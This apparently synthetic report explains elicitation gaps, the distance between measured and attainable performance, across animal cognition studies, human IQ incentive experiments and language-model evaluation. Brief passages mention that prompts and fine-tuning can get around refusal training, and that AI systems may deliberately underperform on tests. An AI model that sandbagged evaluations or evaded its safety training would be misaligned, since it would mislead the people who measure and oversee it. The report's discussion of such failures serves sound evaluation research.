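# Elicitation gaps: why capability tests underestimate animals, people and AI systems, and how to design tests that do not

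## What an elicitation gap is and how much a failed test shows

An elicitation gap is the difference between the score an animal, person or AI system gets on a test and the score they could get if the tester did more to bring out the ability being tested. The gap matters when researchers want to conclude from a failure that the ability is missing, because subjects also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability.

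An experiment on goldfish shows how a failed test can have more than one explanation. Rats that run down an alley for a large food reward slow down when the reward is suddenly reduced, and they end up slower than rats that have always received the small reward. Crespi reported this in 1942, after cutting the reward from 256 food pellets to 16. In a similar experiment in 1967, Lowes and Bitterman cut the reward for goldfish from 40 worms to 4, and the fish kept swimming as fast as before. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, recounts Bitterman's explanation that the rats had come to expect the large reward and were disappointed, while fish form no expectations and learn only to link a stimulus with a response. Goldfish may also form expectations that this procedure, with worms as the reward and swimming speed as the measure, did not reveal. Fish that got 4 worms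 throughout swam more slowly than those that got 40, so they probably noticed the quantity, but that fits both explanations.

### The gap as a subtraction

In this report, a subject's capability, or ability, is what it would do reliably if it understood the task, had the means and tried. Performance is what the subject does on a given test. Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a subject to show a capability it has, such as offering a rat a better reward or giving a language model (an AI system trained to produce text) a clearer instruction. Testers observe only performance. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers infer animals' cognition from their behaviour, which emotion, motivation and chance also influence.

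The gap can then be written as

G(e) = S(e) − S(0)

where S(0) is the score the tester measured and S(e) is the score the same subject reaches when the tester adds a stated amount of extra elicitation, e. The size of the gap depends on e. Suppose a language model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of single attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a paper on how training changes the reasoning of language models, gives the formula for several attempts: a model that succeeds with probability p in one attempt succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten attempts the 5% becomes 40%, and with a hundred it becomes 99%. The same model on the same problems therefore has a gap of 35 points or of 94, depending on how many attempts the tester allows, and neither figure is the true one. A hundred attempts are a reasonable allowance where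 a program can check every answer automatically. They are a generous one where somebody has to pick the right answer out of a hundred without such a check.

Extra elicitation can also mean supplying part of the work. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tests models that process images as well as text, and compares a model's score when it works alone ("natural capability") with its score when experimenters supply correct results for the steps that the task builds on ("intrinsic capability"). The difference is an elicitation gap with a precisely stated e, although it concerns a narrower skill. If a model is given the readings from a chart and draws the right conclusion, the result shows that it can draw the conclusion, but not whether it can read the chart.

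Since e has no natural upper limit, a measured gap is best treated as a minimum, provided that the extra effort brought out the ability and did not teach it. Even if ten attempts reveal no gap, a better instruction might have revealed one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the computing power needed to fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen set of examples) until it shows the capability. If the amount is very small relative to the original training, they count this as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

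AI papers define "capability" in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* treats a question as within a model's range if the chance of success in a single attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires reliable success within a compute limit, to exclude lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) equates capability with a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, which leaves little room for an ability that no test has yet revealed. The definition given above also requires reliability, but adds the condition that the subject tried.

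### Performance and competence

The idea that subjects know more than they show has a well-known source in the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with ordinary slips. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker can follow a sentence about a dog who bit a cat, but may lose track if the sentence also says who fed the cat and who yelped, because it exceeds their working memory. By contrast, someone who speaks only English does not understand Mandarin because they lack the knowledge itself.

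Competence in this sense is close to capability, but it refers to what a subject knows, while capability refers to what the subject would do. A speaker may know all the grammar in a two-hundred-word sentence and still be unable to follow it by ear. Such memory limits don't count against competence, but they do count against capability unless the tester allows pencil and paper.

Psychologists have used the distinction to redesign tests. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for where they will land. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore used a test that required only looking. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

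A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might be the only obstacle. One project taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived in a human household. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary was far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax. Firestone considers it safer, given this result, to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. That conclusion still depends heavily on one animal and on whether the researchers found the obstacle that mattered.

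Firestone asks that comparisons between people and machines meet the same standard, and calls such comparisons "species-fair". Some image-recognition systems confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects such as a crossword puzzle, and observers concluded that the systems do not see as people do. But the systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that the picture showed nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. A restricted list of labels does not explain every failure, however. Nine neural networks of a type then common in image recognition stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, even though people and networks had the same two answers available.

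### Why trying is part of the definition

Philosophers drew a version of this distinction before Chomsky did. According to an account that goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted this account to AI. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", meaning whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They use the word for convenience and do not claim that models have a will.

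The condition excludes correct answers that are better explained as repetition than as an attempt at the task. Without it, a model would count as able to do anything it reliably gets right under some set of circumstances. A tester could then instruct a model to output 57 whatever the question, ask for the sum of 23 and 34, and receive the correct answer. By writing the matching answer into every instruction, the tester could get a perfect addition score from a model that was only repeating numbers.

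It also protects against the opposite mistake, which matters more for elicitation gaps. AI companies commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, partly so that the models will decline harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that the ability to produce such content survives this training. The training involves very few updates compared with earlier training, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. On their account, the training changes how often the model tries to produce the content, but not whether it succeeds when it tries. A tester who scored every refusal as a failure would therefore report that the model lacked an ability when it had only not tried to use it.

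A tester can check whether a model was trying to add by changing the question. Replacing "23 + 34" with "24 + 34" should change the answer, while replacing it with "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Harding and Sharadin propose discarding every answer that fails either check and counting successes among the rest, though they note that the result becomes less reliable when only a few answers remain. A subject that works out each sum correctly and then reports one more than the answer passes both checks, so it looks like a subject that tried and failed. Detecting deliberate underperformance requires other methods.

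The conditional account also helps to sort elicitation techniques. Showing a model a few solved examples helps it settle on the task it should attempt, while getting it to write out its reasoning step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. A tester who knows whether the model is attempting the wrong task or failing at the right one can choose the technique that fits.

Critics have long objected that some subjects cannot try. If safety training were so thorough that no prompt led a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem for the simple version and point to an existing amendment, which requires that the subject have a practically available action that would lead to success. Under this amendment, a subject lacks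 an ability if it can never make the attempt that success depends on.

### How far a pass or a failure should move an estimate

A pass is usually stronger evidence than a failure, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that before the test there is a 50% chance that a subject has the ability. Subjects that have it pass 60% of the time, because confusion or boredom makes them fail the other 40%. Subjects that lack it pass 5% of the time, by luck. In a group of 200, 60 of the 100 subjects with the ability pass, and so do 5 of the 100 without it. Subjects with the ability therefore account for 60 of the 65 passes, so a pass raises the estimate from 50% to 92%. They also account for 40 of the 135 failures, so a failure lowers the estimate only to 30%.

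The test's weak point is that only 60% of subjects with the ability pass it. If better elicitation raised that rate to 95%, a failure would leave only a 5% probability that the subject has the ability. The table varies this pass rate while keeping the starting probability at 50% and the rate of lucky passes at 5%.

| Subjects with the ability pass | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
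|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 80% | 46% |
| 60% of the time | 92% | 30% |
| 95% of the time | 95% | 5% |

A pass is fairly good evidence in every row. A failure is almost worthless as evidence on the worst of these tests, but as informative as a pass on the best. Good elicitation therefore helps mostly by making failures more informative.

This pattern holds only if subjects without the ability rarely pass. If they can pass some other way, such as by memorising the answers, a pass is weak evidence too. The example also treats an ability as something a subject either has or lacks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present. A single low score is often not enough to distinguish complete absence from partial presence.

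A tester has to decide how unlikely an ability must be before calling it absent. A false negative misses an ability the subject has, and a false positive credits an ability the subject lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains that a high bar for accepting a hypothesis produces more false negatives and a low bar produces more false positives. The right bar depends partly on which mistake does more harm.

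Whether repeating a failed test helps depends on why able subjects fail. If each failure is independent bad luck, a second failure lowers the probability that the subject has the ability from about 30% to 15%, and a third lowers it to 7%. But if the able subjects that fail do so for a fixed reason, such as being unable to tell the colours of the stimuli apart, they will fail every time, and further failures leave the probability at about 30%. Failing a different test, with flaws unrelated to those of the original, would lower it to 15%.

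The same holds for language models. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because unstable output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer may have caused it. Repeating the item averages out unstable output, but it doesn't fix ambiguous wording or scoring software that rejects a correct answer because of its format. If a model fails a hundred independent attempts, a standard statistical rule puts its success rate below about 3%, but only under the conditions of those attempts.

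A test can therefore produce stable scores without measuring cognition. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, describe a study in which chimpanzees repeated 13 tasks after two years, and overall their results stayed relatively stable. This suggests that the tasks measure something lasting in the animals, but that could be a trait such as boldness rather than cognition. The same review cites work in which bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better than shy ones on tasks about the physical world.

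### Species differences and contextual variables

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have argued about such failures for decades. Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intellect between non-human species. Macphail proposed keeping the null hypothesis that no such differences exist until somebody refutes it.

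The argument depends on what Bitterman called contextual variables, features of the test situation that affect performance without being part of the intellectual problem. When one species solves a problem and another fails, the failing species may care less about the reward, see the stimuli less clearly, or have wings when the task is suited to hands. Giving both species identical equipment does not remove these differences. Experimenters cannot equalize them either, because according to Macphail it makes no sense to compare how hungry two different species are. Species are known to differ in their senses, whereas a difference in intellect is what the experiment is supposed to establish. Macphail therefore held that nobody may infer a difference in intellect until the contextual explanations have been ruled out.

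Bitterman's remedy was to vary the test conditions systematically. To find out whether a species fails because it is not hungry enough, the experimenter tests it on the same problem at several levels of food deprivation. If it fails at every level, and the species it is being compared with succeeds across a wide range of levels, hunger does not explain the failure. The experimenter then does the same for the other contextual variables until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left. Macphail reports that researchers have rarely used this method. They have mostly assumed that reasonable changes in the conditions would not have mattered. Macphail thought this assumption dangerous, because the history of the field consists largely of demonstrations that a species has a capacity that earlier failures had seemed to rule out.

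Later work on the goldfish largely upheld their failure to slow down after a cut in reward, but not the conclusion about expectations. Rats do not always slow down either. In a runway they fail to do so when the experimenter switches them from a strong sugar solution to a weak one, although the effect appears in how they consume the solution. Rat pups 17 days old showed it in the time they took to attach to a nipple, but not in running speed. The reward and the measure could thus account for the result in fish. Bitterman also later found more direct evidence against his original explanation. Goldfish first saw colours and line orientations in fixed pairs, such as horizontal lines on red. They then learned which of two colours brought food, and after that which of two orientations did. They learned the last task faster when the rewarded orientation had earlier appeared with the rewarded colour.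 The fish had evidently linked one stimulus with another, a kind of learning that Bitterman's explanation had ruled out. By 1987 there were only two reports of goldfish slowing down after a cut in reward, both with methods that Macphail considered doubtful.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, recommend systematic variation for AI as well, using arithmetic as an example. Language models process numbers as tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together, rather than digit by digit. The usual way of splitting a long number into tokens can make a sum harder. When researchers had the models group the digits from right to left, which changed the form of the input but not the arithmetic, performance improved greatly. Mistakes with very large numbers therefore don't necessarily mean that a model cannot reason about quantities.

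The problem with Macphail's position is that a defender could explain away any failure, because there is always another contextual variable to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, more generally, when a result conflicts with a hypothesis, it may be unclear whether to reject the hypothesis or some background assumption about the test. For example, researchers who study whether chimpanzees understand what others see have attributed some negative results to poor experimental design and kept the hypothesis.

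In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, a reply published alongside Macphail's article, Thomas proposes making failures more informative by changing only the intellectual difficulty of a task while keeping the same kinds of stimuli, responses and rewards. Thomas gave rats 300 problems, each run for five trials, in which they were rewarded for choosing the one object that differed from two others. On the second trial, a rat could succeed by remembering which choice had just been rewarded, but on the first trial of a new problem it could beat chance only by using the concept of oddity. The rats did better than chance on second trials from early in training but never did so on first trials. They could evidently perceive the objects and make the choice, and they wanted the reward, so problems with perception, response or motivation don't explain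 the first-trial failures. A different version of the task might still have shown that the rats had the concept, but anyone making that case now has to specify the version. A journal rejected the study for reasons unrelated to its method, and Thomas argues that it is unfair to demand consistent reports of failure when negative results are hard to publish.

Researchers still dispute Macphail's null hypothesis. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from recent research on birds that intelligence does vary across species. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, find no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates, but think species differ in degree, mainly in how far an experimenter must account for contextual variables. If they are right, much of what looks like a difference in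 intelligence is a difference in the size of the elicitation gap. The null hypothesis may well be too strong, but Macphail's point about single failures does not depend on it.

### Three preconditions of a fair animal test

Schubiger and colleagues set out three preconditions that every tested animal should meet:

- It can easily perceive the apparatus and tell the stimuli apart.
- It has the motor skills to handle the apparatus easily.
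- It is motivated enough to take part and pay attention.

Designers can do a good deal to ensure that animals can perceive and handle the test materials. Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind, unlike most females, so researchers have used blue and yellow or black and white stimuli. Marmosets also have claws instead of the fingernails typical of primates, which matters for any task that involves manipulating objects. Experimenters have tested mouse lemurs, which are active at night, under infrared light. Comparing closely related species makes both preconditions easier to meet.

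Motivation is harder to control, and it can change during a test. In one memory experiment, marmosets did a very simple version of the task, with no delay, both before and after the harder versions. They scored above chance both times but worse the second time, which suggested that they could still solve the task but were less motivated.

An animal that meets all three preconditions can still misunderstand the task, and people and AI systems may have reasons to hide what they can do. The causes of an elicitation gap are too little reason to try, fear, confusion about the task, demands unrelated to the skill, a task unlike those where the skill is useful, too few resources, and deliberate underperformance.

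## Subjects that have little reason to try

### Helpful pointing and hidden food

In the object-choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque containers while a screen blocks the animal's view. The experimenter then indicates the right container, for example by pointing or staring at it, and the animal may open one. Chimpanzees do poorly. Domestic dogs do better, and children pass at an early age, in some versions before they can talk. Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, point out that the apes want the food and that in other situations they readily look where a person looks or points. Their failure to use the gesture must therefore have another cause.

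One explanation is that chimpanzees do not expect others to tell them where food is hidden. Chimpanzees that find food call out when there is enough to share, but stay silent when one animal could keep it all. In experiments, a chimpanzee that knows where food is hidden does not spontaneously show others. Chimpanzees therefore have little reason to interpret an outstretched arm as helpful information about where food is. Dogs, by contrast, descend from animals that people bred to cooperate with them. However, the comparison with dogs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dog and primate studies differ systematically in how experimenters prepared the animals, whether a barrier stood between animal and food, and which cues the experimenters gave.

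A better test keeps the species and the task the same and changes only whether the subject is cooperating or competing. *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks* (Hare and Tomasello, 2004) reports four experiments that did this with two tasks, an object-choice task and one that required telling locations apart. The chimpanzees did better at both when competing than when cooperating. In the cooperative version of the object-choice task, a human pointed at the container that held the food and looked back and forth between it and the ape, and the chimpanzees chose at chance. In the competitive version, a human strained to reach the container and failed, and the same chimpanzees found the food more often than chance.

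Reaching looks like pointing, but a person straining towards a bucket is not trying to tell the ape anything. The apes may simply have worked out that the person wanted what was in it. Herrmann and Tomasello therefore tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos in two conditions, in both of which the human addressed the ape. Beforehand, one experimenter let each ape take food ten times, while another pulled the food away whenever the ape approached. In the test, the generous experimenter pointed at the container with the food and said "Look here". The other held out an arm towards it, palm first, and said "No, don't take this one" before turning away. The apes chose correctly 69% of the time after the prohibition and 56% of the time after the helpful gesture. Chance was 50%, and only the score after the prohibition was reliably above it. Nine of the twelve apes did better with the prohibition,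 two did worse and one did equally well.

The averages hide the fact that nine of the twelve apes scored exactly 50% with the helpful gesture, while two scored 90%. If the apes had been guessing at random, only about a quarter of them would be expected to get exactly half of the ten trials right. An ape that always opened the container on the same side would score exactly half, because the food appeared equally often on the left and on the right. Two apes evidently used the gesture, but most may have just kept choosing the same side, which still earned them a piece of banana in half the trials.

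Better performance under competition does not show that the apes had lacked motivation. Herrmann and Tomasello conclude that apes do not understand a cooperative motive to inform, which would be a missing ability. They found the same pattern in 18-month-old children, while 24-month-olds did better with the helpful gesture. If Herrmann and Tomasello are right, there is an elicitation gap in finding food with the help of a human gesture, but not in understanding helpful pointing. The prohibition let the apes find food without that understanding.

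Competition does not guarantee a better score, however. MacLean and Hare (2014) gave bonobos and chimpanzees a series of tasks in which a human pointed either helpfully at the object they should choose or competitively at the object they should avoid. The apes used the helpful gestures but not the prohibitive ones. Herrmann and Tomasello had hidden the food in the forbidden container, so the ape had to defy the human to get it, whereas MacLean and Hare rewarded apes for staying away from the forbidden object.

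Rivalry seems to affect how hard primates try, even when there is no gesture to interpret. Experimenters often have to move captive primates between cages, and an animal may refuse to enter a new cage for food. If the experimenter places another animal on the far side of that cage, the first may race in and grab the food it had ignored. This is an informal observation, but the cage and the food stay the same and only the reason to hurry changes.

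### What chimpanzees know about what others see

Competition also changed a long debate about visual perspective taking, the ability to judge what another individual can see. In most earlier experiments, chimpanzees had to cooperate with people. In one, seven chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, and at first they reached towards a person whose head was turned away as often as towards one who faced them. In another, four chimpanzees had to trust a person who had watched the food being hidden rather than one who had not, and they needed hundreds of trials to become proficient. Sceptics could attribute such late successes to learning simple cues.

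Hare, Call and colleagues had chimpanzees compete with each other instead in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). They first established which animal in each pair was dominant, meaning it usually won contests over food. The dominant and the subordinate then waited in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room that held two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier could hide one from the dominant. Across 27 pairs, the nine subordinates analyzed obtained more of the food hidden from the dominant than of the food both animals could see.

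A subordinate could choose the hidden food without any idea of what its rival saw, by watching where the rival went and taking the other piece. To rule this out, the experimenters released the subordinate slightly earlier in a further experiment and kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had committed to one piece. The subordinates still headed for the hidden food. They showed no preference for food behind a transparent barrier, which suggests that they were not simply drawn to barriers. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) extended the method from what a rival sees to what it has seen, by varying whether the dominant had watched the experimenter hide the food.

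In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) tried to replicate the findings in eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. They objected to two of the original measures. The amount of hidden food a subordinate gets is a poor measure of its choice, because the dominant usually takes the visible piece and leaves the other. The direction the subordinate first takes is more relevant, but Hare's team had scored it by agreement between the two experimenters after each trial, without video. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also noticed that their chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door. They therefore recorded which piece the subordinate first reached for or touched, and had a second observer score the reaches from video.

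In the central experiment, with 19 pairs, the subordinates again got more hidden than visible food, but they showed no preference in which piece they reached for first. The subordinate reached first for the visible piece more often in eight pairs and for the hidden piece more often in four, and there was no difference in seven. Two revised versions, one with better barriers and one in which the subordinate reached through a hole in a transparent door, also produced no clear first preference for hidden food. In the last three experiments, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli tested other explanations, including a preference for feeding at the edge of the arena. Even the animals that tended to approach hidden food first did not distinguish barriers that blocked the rival's view from those that did not.

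When members of the original team later repeated the contest, subordinates went for the hidden piece only in some spatial arrangements. They suggested that the space affects how intense the competition is, and so which strategy works best. If two pieces lie close together, a dominant may be able to seize both whatever the subordinate does, so the subordinate gains little by choosing the hidden one. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli had used a slightly smaller arena and placed the food closer together than in the original study, partly because a preprint gave the wrong distance. They had doubted that this mattered, because Hare's chimpanzees had obtained more hidden food in another experiment with the pieces only 50 centimetres apart. But that experiment had no head start, so it could not show which piece the animals would have chosen first.

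The spatial explanation can account for the missing first preference, but less well for the last three experiments, in which some animals had the preference but seemed to ignore whether the barrier blocked the view. The two teams got opposite results on that point, with different animals. The positive findings, which include a control with transparent barriers and a later repetition, make it more likely than not that some chimpanzees can use what a rival sees. It is less certain how widely they do so, because the samples were only seven to eleven animals.

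A competitive test can also give subjects a reason to hold back. In 24% to 34% of trials in the central replication, depending on how many pieces were hidden, subordinates did not reach for anything before the rival entered. In the next experiment the figure was 45% on test trials, and one female, paired only with the dominant male, never responded. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli suspected that the animals feared retaliation.

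Adding competition does not make every species pass. In *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003) ran the same kind of contest with eleven capuchin monkeys, again in 27 pairs. When both monkeys entered together, subordinates obtained 76% of the hidden food and 3% of the visible food in trials with one piece of each. When subordinates had a head start and had to choose before the dominant came in, they no longer preferred the hidden food. The capuchins had plenty of reason to compete, but they had probably succeeded in the first condition by reacting to the dominant's movements. Without the head-start trials, the results would have looked like evidence that capuchins know what other monkeys can see.

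### Cooperation that benefits the ape

Apes can also succeed in a cooperative setting if they stand to gain from it. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, published in 2025, Townrow and Krupenye tested three male bonobos. Each bonobo watched somebody hide a treat under one of several cups. A human partner sat opposite and either saw the hiding place too or had their view blocked. The partner then looked for the treat, and the bonobo received it if the search succeeded. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the partner had not seen where the treat was. They evidently kept track of what their partner knew and acted on it.

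Three bonobos are a very small sample, and these had long experience of communicating with people. One of them, Kanzi, was well known for having learned to use symbols. The experiment still shows that a rival is not necessary. These apes got food by pointing, whereas in most cooperative tests apes had to believe that somebody else was giving food away.

Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, collects further cases in which chimpanzees have an ability but rarely use it. In one experiment, chimpanzees could choose from seven objects to hand to a partner who needed a tool. When they could see the partner's problem, they picked a suitable tool, so they understood what the partner was trying to do. But they mostly waited until the partner asked. A test that counted only spontaneous help would have missed most of this understanding. Similarly, wild bonobos almost never use tools to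 feed, while captive bonobos use many kinds of tools without intensive training.

Yamamoto also warns against assuming that an animal will always try to get the most food for the least effort. Animals sometimes choose food they have to work for over freely available food. Chimpanzees may also value the same food less when treated unequally. A tester who offers food therefore cannot assume that the animal is trying, even if it is hungry.

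Some failures persist even when a test is made competitive. In one test, a human competitor saw an experimenter hide a reward in one of two containers. The experimenter swapped the containers while the competitor was away, so the competitor came back and reached for the wrong one. Children inferred that the reward was in the other container, but chimpanzees and bonobos did not choose accordingly. The apes did look at the other container more often than in trials where the competitor knew about the swap. Later experiments that required no choice and recorded only where apes looked found that they anticipated where a mistaken person would search.

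### Animals that lose interest or drop out

Motivation can also fade during a test. This seems to have happened with the marmosets that repeated a very easy memory task after the harder versions and did worse on it than before. An experimenter who had tested them only at the end would have underestimated their memory. The easy task served as a positive control, a task with the same setup that shows whether the animal can and will take part. The lower scores on it also cast doubt on the results from the harder versions, particularly the later ones.

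Researchers with limited time often test only the animals that take part readily and exclude those that stop altogether. If the excluded animals are merely restless, this barely affects the estimate of the species' ability. But animals that cannot solve the task earn few rewards, so they have little reason to continue. Excluding them would make the species look more able than it is.

In *Does opportunistic testing bias cognitive performance in primates?*, Schubiger, Kissling and Burkart (2019) tested whether slower animals performed worse. They gave 27 marmosets and eight squirrel monkeys six tasks covering self-control, flexibility, quantities and memory, though not every animal did every task. Each animal worked at its own pace, and the researchers stopped testing it only when it had permanently lost interest. Animals that finished a task in the expected time performed no differently from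 those that needed longer, and excluding the slow animals would not have changed the results. On one memory task, for example, the slowest marmoset took 25 days and chose correctly in 66% of trials, while the two fastest took eight days and scored 57% and 60%.

That result is reassuring for researchers who have to set a time limit, but it covers only animals that eventually produced enough data. Three of the eleven marmosets that did only the memory tasks took part in too few trials for any analysis, so nobody knows how they would have scored. The groups were also small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

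In their 2020 review, Schubiger and colleagues conclude that differences in emotion and motivation affect primates' scores mainly through attention, and that these differences are a minor source of error if the experimenter acknowledges and controls for them. Some of the evidence concerns temperament. Long-tailed macaques with high anxiety did worse at reversing a learned choice. Male marmosets that became agitated took part less in a task about hidden objects, but performed as well as the others when they did take part. The marmoset result fits the idea that motivation mostly determines whether an animal attends to a trial, and has little effect once it does.

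The conclusion applies to differences between individuals who face the same task. Some animals are keener than others, and an experimenter can wait until each one is paying attention. The incentives built into the task could still be important. The same review lists competitive cues among the changes that improved chimpanzees' scores in the object-choice task. An ape may watch a pointing finger closely and still see no reason to act on it. If this is true of most chimpanzees, waiting for each animal's attention will not correct the species' score.

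### Paying people to try

With people, experimenters can isolate motivation more directly by paying a random half of the test-takers for good results. Everyone gets the same questions, so a difference in scores shows the effect of the payment.

*Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth et al., 2011) includes a meta-analysis of experiments that offered people rewards for their performance on intelligence tests. Across 2,008 participants, rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. The gain was about 14 points in groups with below-average IQ and 4 points in groups with above-average IQ. In a second study, observers watched short videos of 251 adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard they tried. The boys' IQ scores predicted later outcomes such as employment and criminal convictions, but less well after the researchers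 adjusted for effort. Low scores seemed to be partly due to boys not caring about the test.

The average of 10 points is probably too high. Critics have noted that the meta-analysis included studies of rewards by the psychologist Stephen Breuning, which had reported large effects. In the 1980s, a US government inquiry found that Breuning had fabricated data in research on drugs. The inquiry's findings do not show that he fabricated the reward studies too, but they are a good reason not to rely on those studies.

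More recent experiments found a much smaller effect. *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) reported six studies with more than 4,000 healthy adult volunteers. People who said they had tried harder scored higher, with a correlation of roughly 0.3. But offering money to randomly chosen participants raised scores by only about two or three IQ points, so the correlation is a poor guide to what extra effort would achieve. People who find the questions manageable may try harder because they are doing well, just as a marmoset that earns rewards has more reason to continue.

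The two estimates also concern different people. Adults who volunteer for a study may already be trying about as hard as they can, so paying them would add little, while bored schoolchildren may have room to try harder. Neither estimate shows how much motivation affects intelligence test scores in general, and the larger one should not be used to correct an individual's score.

*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy and colleagues, 2019) compared two groups that might differ in this way. It gave 447 high-school students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international survey that ranks countries by how well their 15-year-olds do. Just before the test, some of the American students were given an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and told they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The students in Shanghai received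 a similar offer in Chinese currency. Nobody knew about the money in advance, so any gain had to come from effort on the test itself, not from extra study.

The American students attempted more questions and got more of them right when money was at stake. The students in Shanghai did about equally well with and without it. The researchers estimated that the same improvement across the country would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th place in the 2012 PISA mathematics ranking. The exact rank is less certain than the difference in how the two groups responded, because it extrapolates from a few schools to a whole country and assumes that students in other countries would not improve if they were paid too.

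The effect on a comparison follows from the definition of the gap. For two groups A and B,

S_A(0) − S_B(0) = [S_A(e) − S_B(e)] − [G_A(e) − G_B(e)]

The measured difference between two groups equals the difference they would show with the extra incentive, minus the difference between their gaps. If both groups have a gap of ten points, both scores are too low, but the difference between them is accurate. If one group has a gap of ten and the other has none, groups that would score the same with the incentive will score ten points apart without it. Comparisons between species have the same problem when a task gives one species more reason to try than the other.

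### Giving subjects a reason to try

The studies above support changing what the subject gains before changing the size of the reward. An ape that ignores a person helpfully pointing to food may act on the same information when a rival wants the food, or when informing a partner brings the ape its own treat. Since competition helped in some designs and not in others, a tester who has the time should run both cooperative and competitive versions with the same animals and alternate the order, as Herrmann and Tomasello did. The tester should also record the first choice separately from the total food obtained, to avoid crediting a subordinate for picking up what a rival left behind.

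Tests should give little reward for guessing. With two containers, an animal that ignores the cue gets food half the time, but with nine it gets food in only one trial in nine. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task with nine options than with two, even though there were more places to confuse. In the 2019 study of slow marmosets, most tasks also had a wait of 10 to 15 seconds after a wrong choice, to discourage mistakes. Better food can also help. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys told quantities apart more accurately when the food reward was of higher quality.

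Experimenters need to check on every trial that the animal is paying attention. The marmoset experimenters called the animal's name, said "look" and made sure it was paying attention before they went on. An easy control task at the start, at intervals and at the end shows whether the animal is still taking part, and a falling score on it is a reason to stop for the day. When animals drop out, the report should give their number and any scores they had, so that readers can judge whether the animals that left were the weaker ones.

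For people, the most informative design is to offer a random half of the participants payment for correct answers immediately before the test. If the paid half does no better, lack of incentive probably doesn't explain a low score, at least for that sum and that group. If it does better, the difference directly measures the gap for that incentive. Larger rewards are not always better for people and animals, because very high stakes can harm performance. Testers have also tried offering rewards to language models.

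## Fear, stress and high stakes

An animal can want the reward and still score badly because it is afraid. Fear may keep it away from the test, so the tester learns nothing about the ability. Or the animal may take part but do worse than it would if calm. A tester can spot avoidance by counting missing responses, but a frightened animal's wrong answers look the same as a calm animal's.

### Timid and agitated primates

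Agitated male marmosets avoided a task about hidden objects, completing fewer trials. They raised the fur on their tails, gave the calls marmosets use to mob a threat, and watched their surroundings instead of the apparatus. According to Schubiger and colleagues, this did not lower their scores because the experimenters ended a session if a marmoset refused to choose in four trials in a row, and left inattentive trials out of the analysis. Under looser rules, the males would probably have looked less able than the females, which may explain earlier reports that female marmosets outperform males.

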